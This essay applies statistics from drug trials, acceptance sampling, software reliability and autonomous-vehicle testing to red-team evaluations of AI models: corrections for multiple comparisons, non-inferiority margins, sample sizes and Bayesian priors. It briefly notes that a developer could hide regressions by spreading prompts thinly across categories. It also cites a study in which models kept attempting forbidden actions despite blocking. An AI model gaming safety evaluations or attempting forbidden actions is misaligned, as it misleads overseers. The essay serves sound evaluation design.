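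The shorter list is easier to investigate, but it is probably too short. Measles vaccines are known to cause measles-like rashes, and eight vaccinated children had one, compared with one control. EMEA makes the general point that the plausibility of a flag depends on what is already known about the drug's pharmacology, which a p-value leaves out. (Hierarchical models, which let similar side effects inform one another, are another way to use the grouping.)

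A red-team evaluator could treat hazard categories as the body systems and specific kinds of harm as the events. The procedure would help decide which of several hundred kinds of failure to investigate first. It would be a bad way to clear a model, because limiting the average share of mistakes in a list does not specifically limit mistakes about weapons, and a kind of harm left off the list has not been shown to be rare.

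### The same correction can favour the model or count against it

Every significance test weighs the evidence against a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis. In a search for harm, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is within the limit, so the 5% error rate is the risk of a false alarm. In a test to show safety, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the limit, so the 5% error rate is the risk of accepting a dangerous model. The Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted error rate for each test in both cases, so it protects the developer in a search for harm and the public in a test to show safety.

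Suppose evaluators again test 12 categories with 300 prompts each, but set a stricter limit of 0.1% and want to raise an alarm about any category clearly above it. A category exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of at least one failure, a 3.7% chance of at least two and a 0.36% chance of at least three. Without a correction, two failures raise the alarm. With the Bonferroni correction, each category can have only a 0.42% chance of a false alarm, so raising the alarm takes three failures.

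| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm at two failures | Chance of an alarm at three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, exactly at the limit | 3.7% | 0.36% |
| 0.5%, five times the limit | 44% | 19% |
| 1%, ten times the limit | 80% | 58% |

With the correction, the evaluators miss a category at five times the limit about 80% of the time. But if all twelve categories are exactly at the limit, the correction cuts the chance of at least one false alarm from 36% to 4%. That trade-off would be worthwhile if an alarm meant withdrawing the model. If an alarm only means running more prompts in the flagged category, the uncorrected rule is better, and a fresh sample can then identify the false alarms.

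If the evaluators have to show that the failure rate in each category is below 0.1%, each category needs 2,995 prompts without a failure at the ordinary 5% level. If they apply Bonferroni to make separate claims about the categories, each needs 5,478, so in this case the correction makes the developer's task harder.

A small sample also helps a careless developer when the test looks for harm, because it rarely finds any, but not when the test must show safety, because it provides too little evidence. Treating the lack of an alarm as a pass confuses the two null hypotheses. For example, a category with one failure in 300 prompts raises no alarm at the 0.1% limit, but the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.57%, almost sixteen times that limit.

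### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Readers can also mistake a statistically insignificant difference between two models for evidence that they are equally safe. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on disallowed requests that combine text with images, and it scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the hate category. The system card states that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Chance could plausibly explain the lower score, but this does not show that the new model is as safe as the old one. Readers can judge how reassuring the result is only if they know how large a decline the test could have detected.

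Suppose the old model fails on one of 200 hateful prompts and the new model fails on four of another 200. If the two models were equally safe, the new one would do at least this much worse than the old one about 19% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.19, far from significant. But the observed failure rate has quadrupled, from 0.5% to 2%, and an approximate 95% upper bound on the increase is 3.9 percentage points.

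A test of this size would usually miss even a fourfold increase in the true failure rate. If the rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, only about 18% of tests would find a significant difference. When the old model has no failures, a Bonferroni correction for twelve categories raises the number of failures the new model needs for a significant decline from five in 200 prompts to eight. A developer could therefore keep regressions out of its report by testing more categories with few prompts in each and correcting for all of them.

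Regulators do not let drug companies conclude from a non-significant difference that a new drug is no worse than an old one. ICH E9 calls this inference inappropriate, and FDA's 2022 guidance notes that a test may fail to reject the null hypothesis just because the sample was too small.

Even careful research can substitute one statement for the other. The abstract of *Mind the GAP*, a study of tool-using AI agents, reports that blocking forbidden actions had "no detectable deterrent effect" on attempts to take them. Its introduction makes the stronger claim that models attempt such actions "at the same rate" with and without blocking. The study has over 17,000 data points, so the effect may well be small. But a claim of equal rates requires a confidence interval for the difference and a decision about what difference is too small to matter.

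### Setting a margin in advance

The standard way to make that decision in drug testing is a non-inferiority trial, in which a company tries to show that its drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin, the largest loss that doctors would accept. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin. The company has to reject that hypothesis, so it no longer benefits when a small or badly designed sample fails to find a difference.

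For a model, the evaluators first choose a margin, the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate, say one percentage point. They then compute a one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase and accept the new model only if the bound is below the margin. The model with four failures against one does not pass, because its bound is 3.9 points. A model with no failures in 200 prompts would not pass either, even if the old model also had none. The new model's failure rate could be as high as 1.5% and the old model's could be zero, so the increase could be as high as 1.5 points. With no failures in 300 prompts, the bound falls to 0.99 points and the new model passes.

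If the developer wants to claim that no category has become worse by more than the margin, every category has to pass. This is the co-primary rule again, so each comparison can use the full 5% error. The margins can differ between categories. A developer might accept an increase of one point for defamation and a tenth of a point for weapons, as long as it sets both margins before testing. EMEA similarly recommends stating in the trial plan, for composite endpoints, how large an increase in the most serious events the trial will be able to rule out.

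ICH E9 requires companies to justify the margin on clinical grounds and to make it smaller than the benefit the existing drug has shown over placebo. Otherwise a drug that does nothing could count as "no worse". A safety evaluator can apply the same check. If the old model's safety training reduced its failure rate on a set of prompts from 3% to 1%, the margin must be smaller than two points. With a margin of three points, a model without any safety training would very probably pass a large enough test.

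Careless testing can still favor the company in a non-inferiority trial, because it tends to make the two drugs look alike, whereas in an ordinary trial it tends to hide the effect the company hopes to find. Weak prompts can likewise make two models look alike. If neither model ever fails on them, the bound on the increase in failures may be tight, but it applies only to attacks that both models resist easily. The test should therefore include attacks known to succeed against the old model or a deliberately weakened one.

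A margin also limits only the change from one model to the next. If each of five successive models is one point worse than the one before it, every comparison stays within a margin slightly above one point, but the fifth model is five points worse than the original. Developers can prevent this drift by comparing every new model with the same early one, or by requiring it to meet an absolute limit as well, such as the 1% in the running example.

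The details of these rules are still changing for medicines. EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comments until May 2026, is meant to replace two older documents, one on choosing the margin and one on switching between claims of superiority and non-inferiority.

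## Choosing the number of prompts and the failures allowed

An absolute limit, such as the 1% in the running example, is useful only if a good model has a fair chance of meeting it in the test. The shortest test uses 299 prompts per category and allows no failures. Even a model with a failure rate of 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the limit, passes this test in all twelve categories only about 3% of the time.

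### Two ways for a test to go wrong

In quality engineering, the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a product that is no better than the limit. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a product that is good enough to accept. In a safety test, the public bears the consumer's risk and the developer bears the producer's risk.

The all-must-pass rule keeps the consumer's risk at or below 5% for any number of categories, but the producer's risk grows with each added category. For the model with a 0.1% failure rate, the producer's risk is 26% with one category, 78% with five and 97% with twelve.

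A high producer's risk is also a problem for the public. If nearly all good models fail, a failed test gives little information about a model, and developers have a reason to look for easier prompts or repeat the test until the model passes.

### Allowing a few failures

Manufacturers who inspect a sample from a delivery rarely require it to be free of defects. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that an acceptance sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the largest number of defects c at which the buyer still accepts the delivery. Evaluators can plan a red-team test the same way, by choosing c and then finding the smallest n for which a model with a 1% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of c or fewer failures. This is the calculation for the upper bound after c failures, solved for the number of prompts instead of the failure rate, so dividing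 the Poisson multiplier by the failure rate gives a quick approximation. For one allowed failure, the multiplier is 4.74 and the approximation is 4.74/0.01 = 474 prompts, while the exact number is 473.

The last three columns show how often a model passes all twelve categories if it has the same failure rate in each and the results are independent.

| Failures allowed per category | Prompts per category | Prompts in total | Model at 0.05% | Model at 0.1% | Model at 0.2% |
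|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,588 | 17% | 3% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 473 | 5,676 | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| 2 | 628 | 7,536 | 95% | 73% | 18% |
| 3 | 773 | 9,276 | 99% | 91% | 41% |

The consumer's risk is just under 5% in every row, so a model at the limit is about as likely to pass a longer test as a shorter one. The longer tests better distinguish a model with a 0.1% failure rate from one with a 1% rate. With 773 prompts per category, the first averages 0.8 failures per category and rarely has more than three, while the second averages 7.7 and rarely has three or fewer.

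The extra prompts are essential because allowing more failures at a fixed sample size only moves risk from the developer to the public. If the evaluators keep 300 prompts per category and allow one failure, the model with a 0.1% failure rate passes 64% of the time, but the consumer's risk rises from 5% to 20%.

### Deciding which models should pass

To choose a row in the table, evaluators need both the limit and the failure rate at which they want a model to pass. In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, Truett (2013) recommends setting both numbers to the US military, whose testers often set only one. An operating characteristic curve shows the chance of passing at every failure rate. In Truett's example, a system may fail at most 10% of the time. If the testers run 50 trials and allow two failures, a system that fails 5% of the time has only a 54% chance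 of passing.

If the requirement is a single number, the consumer's risk and the producer's risk can't both be low at that number. A system exactly at the requirement either passes or fails, so the two risks add up to 100%. Truett instead proposes choosing one failure rate that should pass and another that should fail, then setting a risk for each. If a system with 10% failures should pass, one with 20% should fail, and each risk may be at most 10%, the plan needs 86 trials and allows 12 failures.

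The number of prompts needed depends largely on how far apart the two rates are. In the running example, evaluators who want a model with a failure rate of 0.1% to pass all twelve categories at least 90% of the time need the plan with 773 prompts per category. To give a model at 0.5%, half the limit, the same chance of passing, they need about 4,600 prompts per category. With only 773, a model at 0.5% would pass less than once in 10,000 tests.

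Evaluators who fixed the number of prompts in advance can publish the upper bound on the failure rate for the number of failures they saw, as well as whether the model passed. If the model has no failures in any category of 773 prompts, the highest bound across the categories is 0.39%, which is more informative than a pass alone. Truett also warns testers to conclude nothing from a sampling plan except whether to accept or reject, but that is stricter than necessary here.

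### Dividing a fixed budget

When every category has the same limit, each should get the same number of prompts, because under the all-must-pass rule the category with the fewest prompts determines what the evaluators can claim.

Stricter limits require more prompts, in inverse proportion to the limit. Suppose the evaluators keep the 1% limit for ten categories but set a 0.01% limit for two severe ones, weapons and child sexual exploitation. If no failures are allowed, the ten ordinary categories need 2,990 prompts in total. Each severe category needs 29,956, according to Kaur, so the two need 59,912, which is 95% of the overall total of 62,902.

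Allowing failures in the ordinary categories then adds little to the cost of testing, because prompts there are a small part of that cost. The table shows how often a good model passes, meaning one whose failure rate is one tenth of the limit in every category.

| Failures allowed, ten ordinary categories | Failures allowed, two severe categories | Prompts in total | Chance that the good model passes |
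|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62,902 | 3% |
| 3 | 0 | 67,642 | 51% |
| 3 | 1 | 102,604 | 78% |

Using less than 8% more prompts raises the good model's chance of passing from 3% to 51%. Raising it to 78% takes another 35,000 prompts, all in the severe categories.

Dividing prompts in inverse proportion to the categories' limits works badly when the budget is far too small. With only 3,600 prompts, each severe category would get about 1,714 and each ordinary one 17. Even with no failures, the bounds would be about 0.17% and 16%, nowhere near the limits. The evaluators would do better to give the ten ordinary categories 299 prompts each, which is enough to clear them, and use the remaining 610 to look for failures in the severe ones. They would have to state that the test cannot show a rate below 0.01% for weapons. Showing a rate that low requires something other than a plain count of failures.

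Severe categories may also warrant a lower consumer's risk, which requires still more prompts. At 1% instead of 5%, a limit of 0.01% takes about 46,000 clean prompts. Kaur derives the standard of evidence from how bad it is to release an unsafe model compared with delaying a safe one. Suppose the release is a hundred times as bad as the delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before the test. To justify release, a clean result then has to be a hundred times as probable for the safe model as for the unsafe one. This takes 915 prompts if "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, and 92,097 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

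### When policy allows no failure

Under the last plan in the table, a model can pass even if it gives real help with a nerve agent in response to one of the 47,437 prompts. That result does show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%, but many developers would still, with good reason, refuse to release the model.

A failure rate describes prompts drawn at random from the attack population, but attackers don't draw at random. Once one finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. A prompt that made up one part in 47,437 of the test could make up most real attacks a week after someone publishes it. Kaur adds that a reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, while even a very long clean run doesn't rule out that the right prompt would produce it.

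Developers can therefore have two rules for a severe category, but should write them down separately. The plan for weapons might read: "The category meets its limit of 0.01% if the model fails on at most one of 47,437 independent prompts. Any expert-confirmed failure blocks the release, whatever the total, until the developer has found and fixed the cause. The developer then repeats the whole test on the changed model with new prompts."

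If the model fails once, the evaluators can report both that the data support a failure rate below 0.01% and that the developer withheld the model because of a confirmed failure. A plan that merged the rules would make it look as though the rate had exceeded the limit.

A no-failure policy raises the producer's risk but cannot raise the consumer's, because it only adds a way for a model to be rejected. A model with a failure rate of 0.001% has a 74% chance of no failures over 29,956 prompts but only a 62% chance over 47,437. A developer can therefore improve its chance of release by testing less, so the plan must also set a minimum number of prompts.

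### How software engineers met the same limit

Engineers who approve software for aircraft and nuclear plants had to do this arithmetic decades ago, for much lower failure rates. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The difficulty is showing that a particular system meets the requirement.

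*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, calculates how long the tests would take. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

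A test that stops at the first failure cannot keep both the producer's and the consumer's risk low either. Butler and Finelli consider tests that stop after a set number of failures and judge the software by how long they took to appear. They hold the producer's risk at 5% and try to distinguish good software from software about ten times worse. The consumer's risk is then above 50% if the test stops at the first failure, about 10% at the second and about 2% at the third. Allowing failures in a red-team test helps for the same reason, because the result no longer depends on a single event.

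Fixing bugs as they appear brings diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up and get fixed first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Some engineers hoped to save time by extrapolating the improvement from these fixes. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% per input to 0.08% between the first and sixth fixes. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar pattern in a command and control system, where the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A developer who patches jailbreaks one at a time should probably expect diminishing returns too.

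Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, provides only limited help. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced only successful products. If engineers start with no opinion about the method, n successes in a row justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product will also succeed. After ten successes, this probability is about 92%, far from the near-certainty that a critical system needs.

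In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. They say testing is now limited more by doubts about the test equipment and about the program that decides whether each output is correct. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Tests of language models face similar constraints. Running 60,000 prompts is feasible, but writing that many independent prompts and grading the responses reliably enough to support a limit of 0.01% is much harder.

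### How many miles a self-driving car must drive

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for more frequent events takes less driving. The cars would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show the same for those events.

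Kalra and Paddock describe these figures as lower bounds, because real cars will have failures. Cars with a death rate 20% below the human one would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Testers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that such cars are safer. If the cars were only 5% better, the distance would be 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving before release, and they suggested simulations, pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence comes in.

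Ten years later, commercial driverless cars have covered almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) counted over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and was adding more than 4 million a week. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports a total of 271 million by September. However, Kalra and Paddock's figure applies only if no deaths occur over that distance.

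Waymo instead compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, and counts crashes that cause serious injury as well as those that cause death. Through March, it reports 94% fewer of these crashes, an estimated 47 fewer. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. With the Poisson multiplier for three failures, Waymo's expected number could be as high as 7.75, still less than a sixth of the human figure. The comparison depends on a fair estimate for human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive on pre-mapped urban roads, and the comparison covers only those.

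About 50 million miles were enough to show a large difference between Waymo and human drivers in crashes of every severity combined. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Developers of language models can likewise measure common failures after release, if they can recognise them in real conversations. But they need evidence about weapons failures before release, because a single one could be a disaster.

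## Stating a probability that every category is safe

A sampling plan sets the rule for accepting a model, but the people who approve a release usually want to know how likely it is that the model is safe. Many of them read "95% confidence" as a 95% probability that it is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for analysing AI evaluations, notes that practitioners misread confidence intervals in this way. The package uses confidence intervals, but the paper describes a Bayesian version as a promising next step, partly because the common reading would then be correct.

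### A prior and a posterior for one category

To turn a test result into a probability that the model is safe, evaluators need a prior distribution, which describes how likely they think each failure rate is before testing. After the test, they use Bayes' rule to multiply the prior probability of each rate by the chance that a model with that rate would produce the observed result, then rescale the products to add up to one. The rescaled products form the posterior distribution.

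For failure rates, statisticians often choose a beta prior, because the update is then very simple. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and gives a failure rate p a probability density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

A beta prior on the model's failure rate, with parameters a and b, has mean a/(a + b). If the model fails on k of n independent prompts, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The prior therefore works like an earlier test with a failures and b passes.

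With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After 300 clean prompts, the posterior is Beta(1, 301), and the chance that the failure rate is below x is 1 − (1 − x)^301. For x = 1%, this is 95.1%. The posterior 95% upper bound is 0.99%, exactly the ordinary confidence bound for 301 clean prompts.

People who misread the confidence level for a single clean category as the probability that it meets the limit get almost the right number, provided they accept the uniform prior. That prior is strange for a model with safety training, because it gives the model a 50% chance of failing on more than half of all harmful prompts and only a 1% chance of meeting the limit.

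### How much the choice of prior matters

Statisticians also use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), to express ignorance. It comes from a rule that gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with the failure rate or a transformation of it, such as the odds. It puts more weight near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. The table compares the uniform and Jeffreys priors with two informative priors, which express expectations about the failure rate. Beta(1, 99) has a mean failure rate of 1%, and Beta(1, 499) has a mean of 0.2%.

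| Prior for one category | Chance of a rate below 1%, before testing | The same after 300 clean prompts | 95% posterior upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 95.1% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.4% | 98.6% | 0.64% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 99) | 63% | 98.2% | 0.75% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 499) | 99.3% | 99.97% | 0.37% |

The Jeffreys prior, which is supposed to add almost no information, gives a smaller bound than an informative prior equivalent to the uniform prior plus 98 clean prompts. These priors give similar answers when a test finds some failures and many passes, but not when it finds no failures. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback conclude that an analysis with a standard "noninformative" prior cannot count as objective when there are no failures. They recommend a prior that reflects what the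 analyst knows.

Winkler and his colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. Winkler and his colleagues instead assume a prior mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 matches both assumptions. The posterior upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

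Most of that improvement comes from the shape of the fitted curve. When a = 0.042, the prior gives a 50% chance that the risk is below two in a billion, which few doctors would assume about a new drug. A prior fitted to two plausible numbers can still be implausible, so evaluators should check what else it implies.

### Why 95% for each category becomes 55% for all twelve

Suppose the evaluators use an independent uniform prior for each of the twelve categories. After the clean run, each category has a 95.1% chance of being below 1%. The chance that all twelve are below it is

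0.951^12 ≈ 0.55.

On the same data, the all-must-pass test accepts the model with 95% confidence. Both calculations are correct, but they average over different things.

The all-must-pass test treats the model as fixed and averages over possible test results. An unacceptable model has at most a 5% chance of passing, no matter how many kinds of unacceptable model there are or how likely the developer was to build one.

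The posterior fixes the test result and averages over possible models, weighted by the prior. Each of the twelve categories then has its own 4.9% chance of being above the 1% limit. There is a 34% chance that exactly one category is above it and an 11% chance that two or more are. A category above the limit would have an average failure rate of 1.3%, so most would exceed it only slightly.

Evaluators with these priors would have to raise the limit to 1.80% to be 95% sure that all twelve categories are below it. This equals the Šidák bound, so with independent uniform priors, adding categories raises the Bayesian limit by as much as a correction for multiple comparisons would.

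So many prompts are needed because of the prior. If each category has a 1% chance of being below the limit before the test, the chance that all twelve are is 0.01^12, or 10^−24. The clean run raised the odds by a factor of more than 10^24, but that brought the probability to only 55%. Other priors give very different probabilities for the same 3,600 prompts.

| Prior | Chance that all twelve are below 1%, before testing | The same after the clean run |
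|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform | 10^−24 | 55% |
| Independent Jeffreys | 5 × 10^−15 | 84% |
| Independent Beta(1, 99) | 0.4% | 80% |
| Independent Beta(1, 287) | 50% | 97% |
| Independent Beta(1, 499) | 92% | 99.6% |
| One uniform failure rate shared by all twelve | 1% | Almost 100% |

Evaluators who start from even odds on the joint claim and treat the categories as independent reach 97% after the test. These assumptions imply a Beta(1, 287) prior for each category, which is the uniform prior plus 286 clean prompts. Even odds are therefore not a neutral starting point, because evaluators who use them this way have in effect assumed a second clean test nearly as large as the real one.

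### Ignorance about the parts and about the whole

Reliability researchers ran into this conflict in the 1990s, when they used component tests to assess whole systems. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, calls it the Bayesian aggregation anomaly. His example is a system that works only if both of its components work. In ten tests, one component fails once and the other never fails.

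An analyst who gives each of two components a uniform prior, updates both priors and then combines them gets an average system failure probability of 23.6%. An analyst who gives the whole system a uniform prior and records one failure in ten gets 16.7%. Both analysts meant to assume nothing, but uniform priors for the two components imply an average system failure probability of 75% before any data, while a uniform prior for the system implies 50%. Guarro concludes that an assessor cannot claim complete ignorance at both levels at once.

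With twelve categories the contradiction is much greater. Independent uniform priors imply a 99.98% chance that a round of twelve prompts, one from each category, contains at least one failure.

The remedy is to choose the prior at one level and derive the other from it. Guarro derives the system's prior from the component priors and applies the test result to the system, and the answers then almost agree. He attributes the small remaining difference to curve fitting. An exact calculation also leaves a gap, 23.9% against 23.6%, because a result for the whole system doesn't show which component failed. If the test has no failures, the answers match exactly because no such information is lost.

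Analysts should set a prior at the level where they know most. Guarro considers it fairly easy to defend a failure probability between 1% and 10% per mission for American launch vehicles, but much harder to defend one for a single valve or circuit board during launch. Analysts who built up predictions from component data often underestimated the risk by a factor of ten or more. He therefore recommends starting with a prior for the whole vehicle and dividing it among the parts, which requires a further assumption, such as that every part has the same average risk.

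A developer could do the same with its release history. If outside testers later found at least one category above the limit in three of its last ten models, that record would be a better basis for a joint prior than separate guesses for each of the twelve categories. The developer would still have to decide how to spread the risk over the categories.

*Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* reports that system-level and component-level analyses almost never agree perfectly. It says that system-level analysis takes little effort but may mislead, while component-level analysis is more accurate but sometimes impractical. It also derives limits on the error that are at most twice the true error. Bishop and Povyakalo instead bounded a system's failure probability from tests of its components without using priors. A follow-up, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed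 for a software-based system* (2022), notes that splitting tests evenly is always best when the components play symmetrical roles, and that the best split is much harder to find otherwise.

### Letting categories inform one another

If the priors are independent, a clean result for fraud does not change the estimated failure rate for theft, which is hard to believe when the same safety training covers both. At the other extreme, if all categories share a single failure rate, 300 clean prompts about defamation are as strong evidence of safety on weapons as 300 clean prompts about weapons.

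A hierarchical model lies between the two, an approach statisticians call partial pooling. It assumes that the log-odds of failure in each category, ln(p/(1 − p)), come from a common normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it estimates μ and σ from all the categories together. Each category's estimate then moves towards the common mean. If σ is near zero, the categories practically share one rate, and if σ is very large, each category's estimate depends almost entirely on its own results.

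Scott and Donald Berry applied the idea to drug side effects in 2004. Their model treats side effects in the same body system as similar, and the body systems themselves as similar to a lesser degree. When several related side effects are all slightly more common in the drug group, the evidence for each therefore becomes stronger. The model weakens the evidence for a side effect that stands out alone, because it shrinks a large difference towards zero when the others are much smaller, as *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* explains.

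de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, found 18 methods that use such groupings, 11 of them Bayesian. They found little evidence that trials use them in practice. They also warn that the results depend on how experts assign events to groups, and that the assumptions behind a grouping can be hard to verify. Evaluators who pooled hazard categories would have to decide, for instance, whether chemical weapons belong with violent crime or with specialized advice.

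AI evaluators have begun to use these models, so far mainly to measure ability. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses them to study a single system from few trials, for example to estimate how much its performance varies between prompt templates. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for tests with as few as 20 data points, or even fewer. The paper demonstrates it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the results for the two domains.

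Twelve separate 95% probabilities do not give the joint probability that all twelve categories are safe, even when one model estimates everything at once. Luettgau and colleagues state that their approach needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because it uses such a model. Their software does make the joint probability easy to calculate, since it describes the posterior with thousands of random draws, each containing a rate for every category. An evaluator can count the share of draws in which all twelve rates are below 1%.

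In the framework's worked example, the prior for overall performance centres on 50% correct. This is sensible for a coding benchmark, but in a test with harmful prompts it would imply, before testing, a less than 1 in 5,000 chance that the failure rate is below 1%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior to catch such problems.

They also treat two models as equivalent if one model's posterior interval lies inside the other's. By this rule, a model with no failures on 50 prompts would be equivalent to one with no failures on 3,000, because under uniform priors the first model's interval (0% to 5.7%) contains the second's (0% to 0.1%). Fixing a margin in advance, as in non-inferiority trials, avoids this.

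### When pooling hides a bad category

Pooling helps most when a category has few prompts and resembles the others. Suppose the weapons category has only 50 prompts, and results from the other eleven categories suggest that failure rates follow a Beta(1, 299) distribution, with a mean of 0.33%. The table shows the probability that the weapons failure rate is below 1%, first using only the weapons prompts and a uniform prior, then using Beta(1, 299) as the prior.

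| Failures in 50 weapons prompts | Weapons prompts alone | With the borrowed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 97% |
| 1 | 9% | 86% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 68% |

Using the borrowed prior saves hundreds of expensive prompts if weapons is like the other categories, but is dangerous if it isn't. With two failures, the observed rate is 4%, four times the limit, yet the pooled analysis still gives a probability above 50% that the category is acceptable. A model with a true weapons failure rate of 3% would show two failures or fewer in 81% of tests.

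A full hierarchical model would re-estimate the common distribution using the weapons failures and pull the category estimates toward it less strongly, but one unusual category among twelve has only a limited effect on that distribution. When all twelve categories are clean, the data also provide very little evidence about how much their true rates differ, so the prior for σ largely determines how much information the categories share.

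Cancer researchers have measured this risk in basket trials, which test one drug on several cancers that share a genetic mutation. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated five groups of 13 patients, assuming that an ineffective drug helps 15% of patients and an effective one helps 45%. They set each method's threshold so that, if the drug worked in no group, the method would wrongly pass any given group 10% of the time.

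When the drug worked in two, three or four of the five groups, the ordinary hierarchical model wrongly passed the remaining groups between 21.6% and 42.1% of the time. Good results in the other groups pulled up the estimates for groups where the drug did nothing. A safety test has the same weakness if most categories are safe and one is not.

Some models can exclude a group from pooling. In the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, which *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* also describes, each group has a set prior probability, often 50%, of belonging to the common distribution. Otherwise the model analyses it alone. With four effective groups and one ineffective group, this version made the error 16.1% of the time. Daniells and colleagues reduced that to 11.2% by pooling a group only if its observed response rate exactly matched that of at least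 one other group, and by adjusting the probability of pooling according to how similar the results were.

The safer version of pooling gains less, detecting the effect 89.8% of the time when the drug worked in all five groups, compared with 88.0% for separate analyses. The rule would also be little help after a test run with no failures, because the twelve observed rates would all be zero and match perfectly. For severe hazards, evaluators should therefore also report the unpooled result, and treat any large difference between the pooled and unpooled results as a reason for more testing.

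### Starting from a partial prior

All these methods need a complete prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that experts can seldom justify one. When tests show few or no failures, the details they invent to complete the prior strongly affect the conclusion, which risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and other reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 0.1%. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and assessors report the result from the one that gives the least favourable posterior.

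For a single clean category, the worst prior is easy to find. The 90% goes on a rate of exactly 0.1%, the highest that the stated belief allows, because this makes a clean result as unlikely as possible for a good model. The other 10% goes on the limit of 1%, the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean result. After 300 clean prompts, the chance that the rate is below the limit is at least

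0.9 × 0.999^300 / (0.9 × 0.999^300 + 0.1 × 0.99^300) ≈ 99.3%.

If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence in the 0.1% rate, the answer is 93.8%. The method therefore still depends on a prior belief, but one that others can easily examine and dispute. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests with a few failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer if assessors can justify more detailed beliefs.

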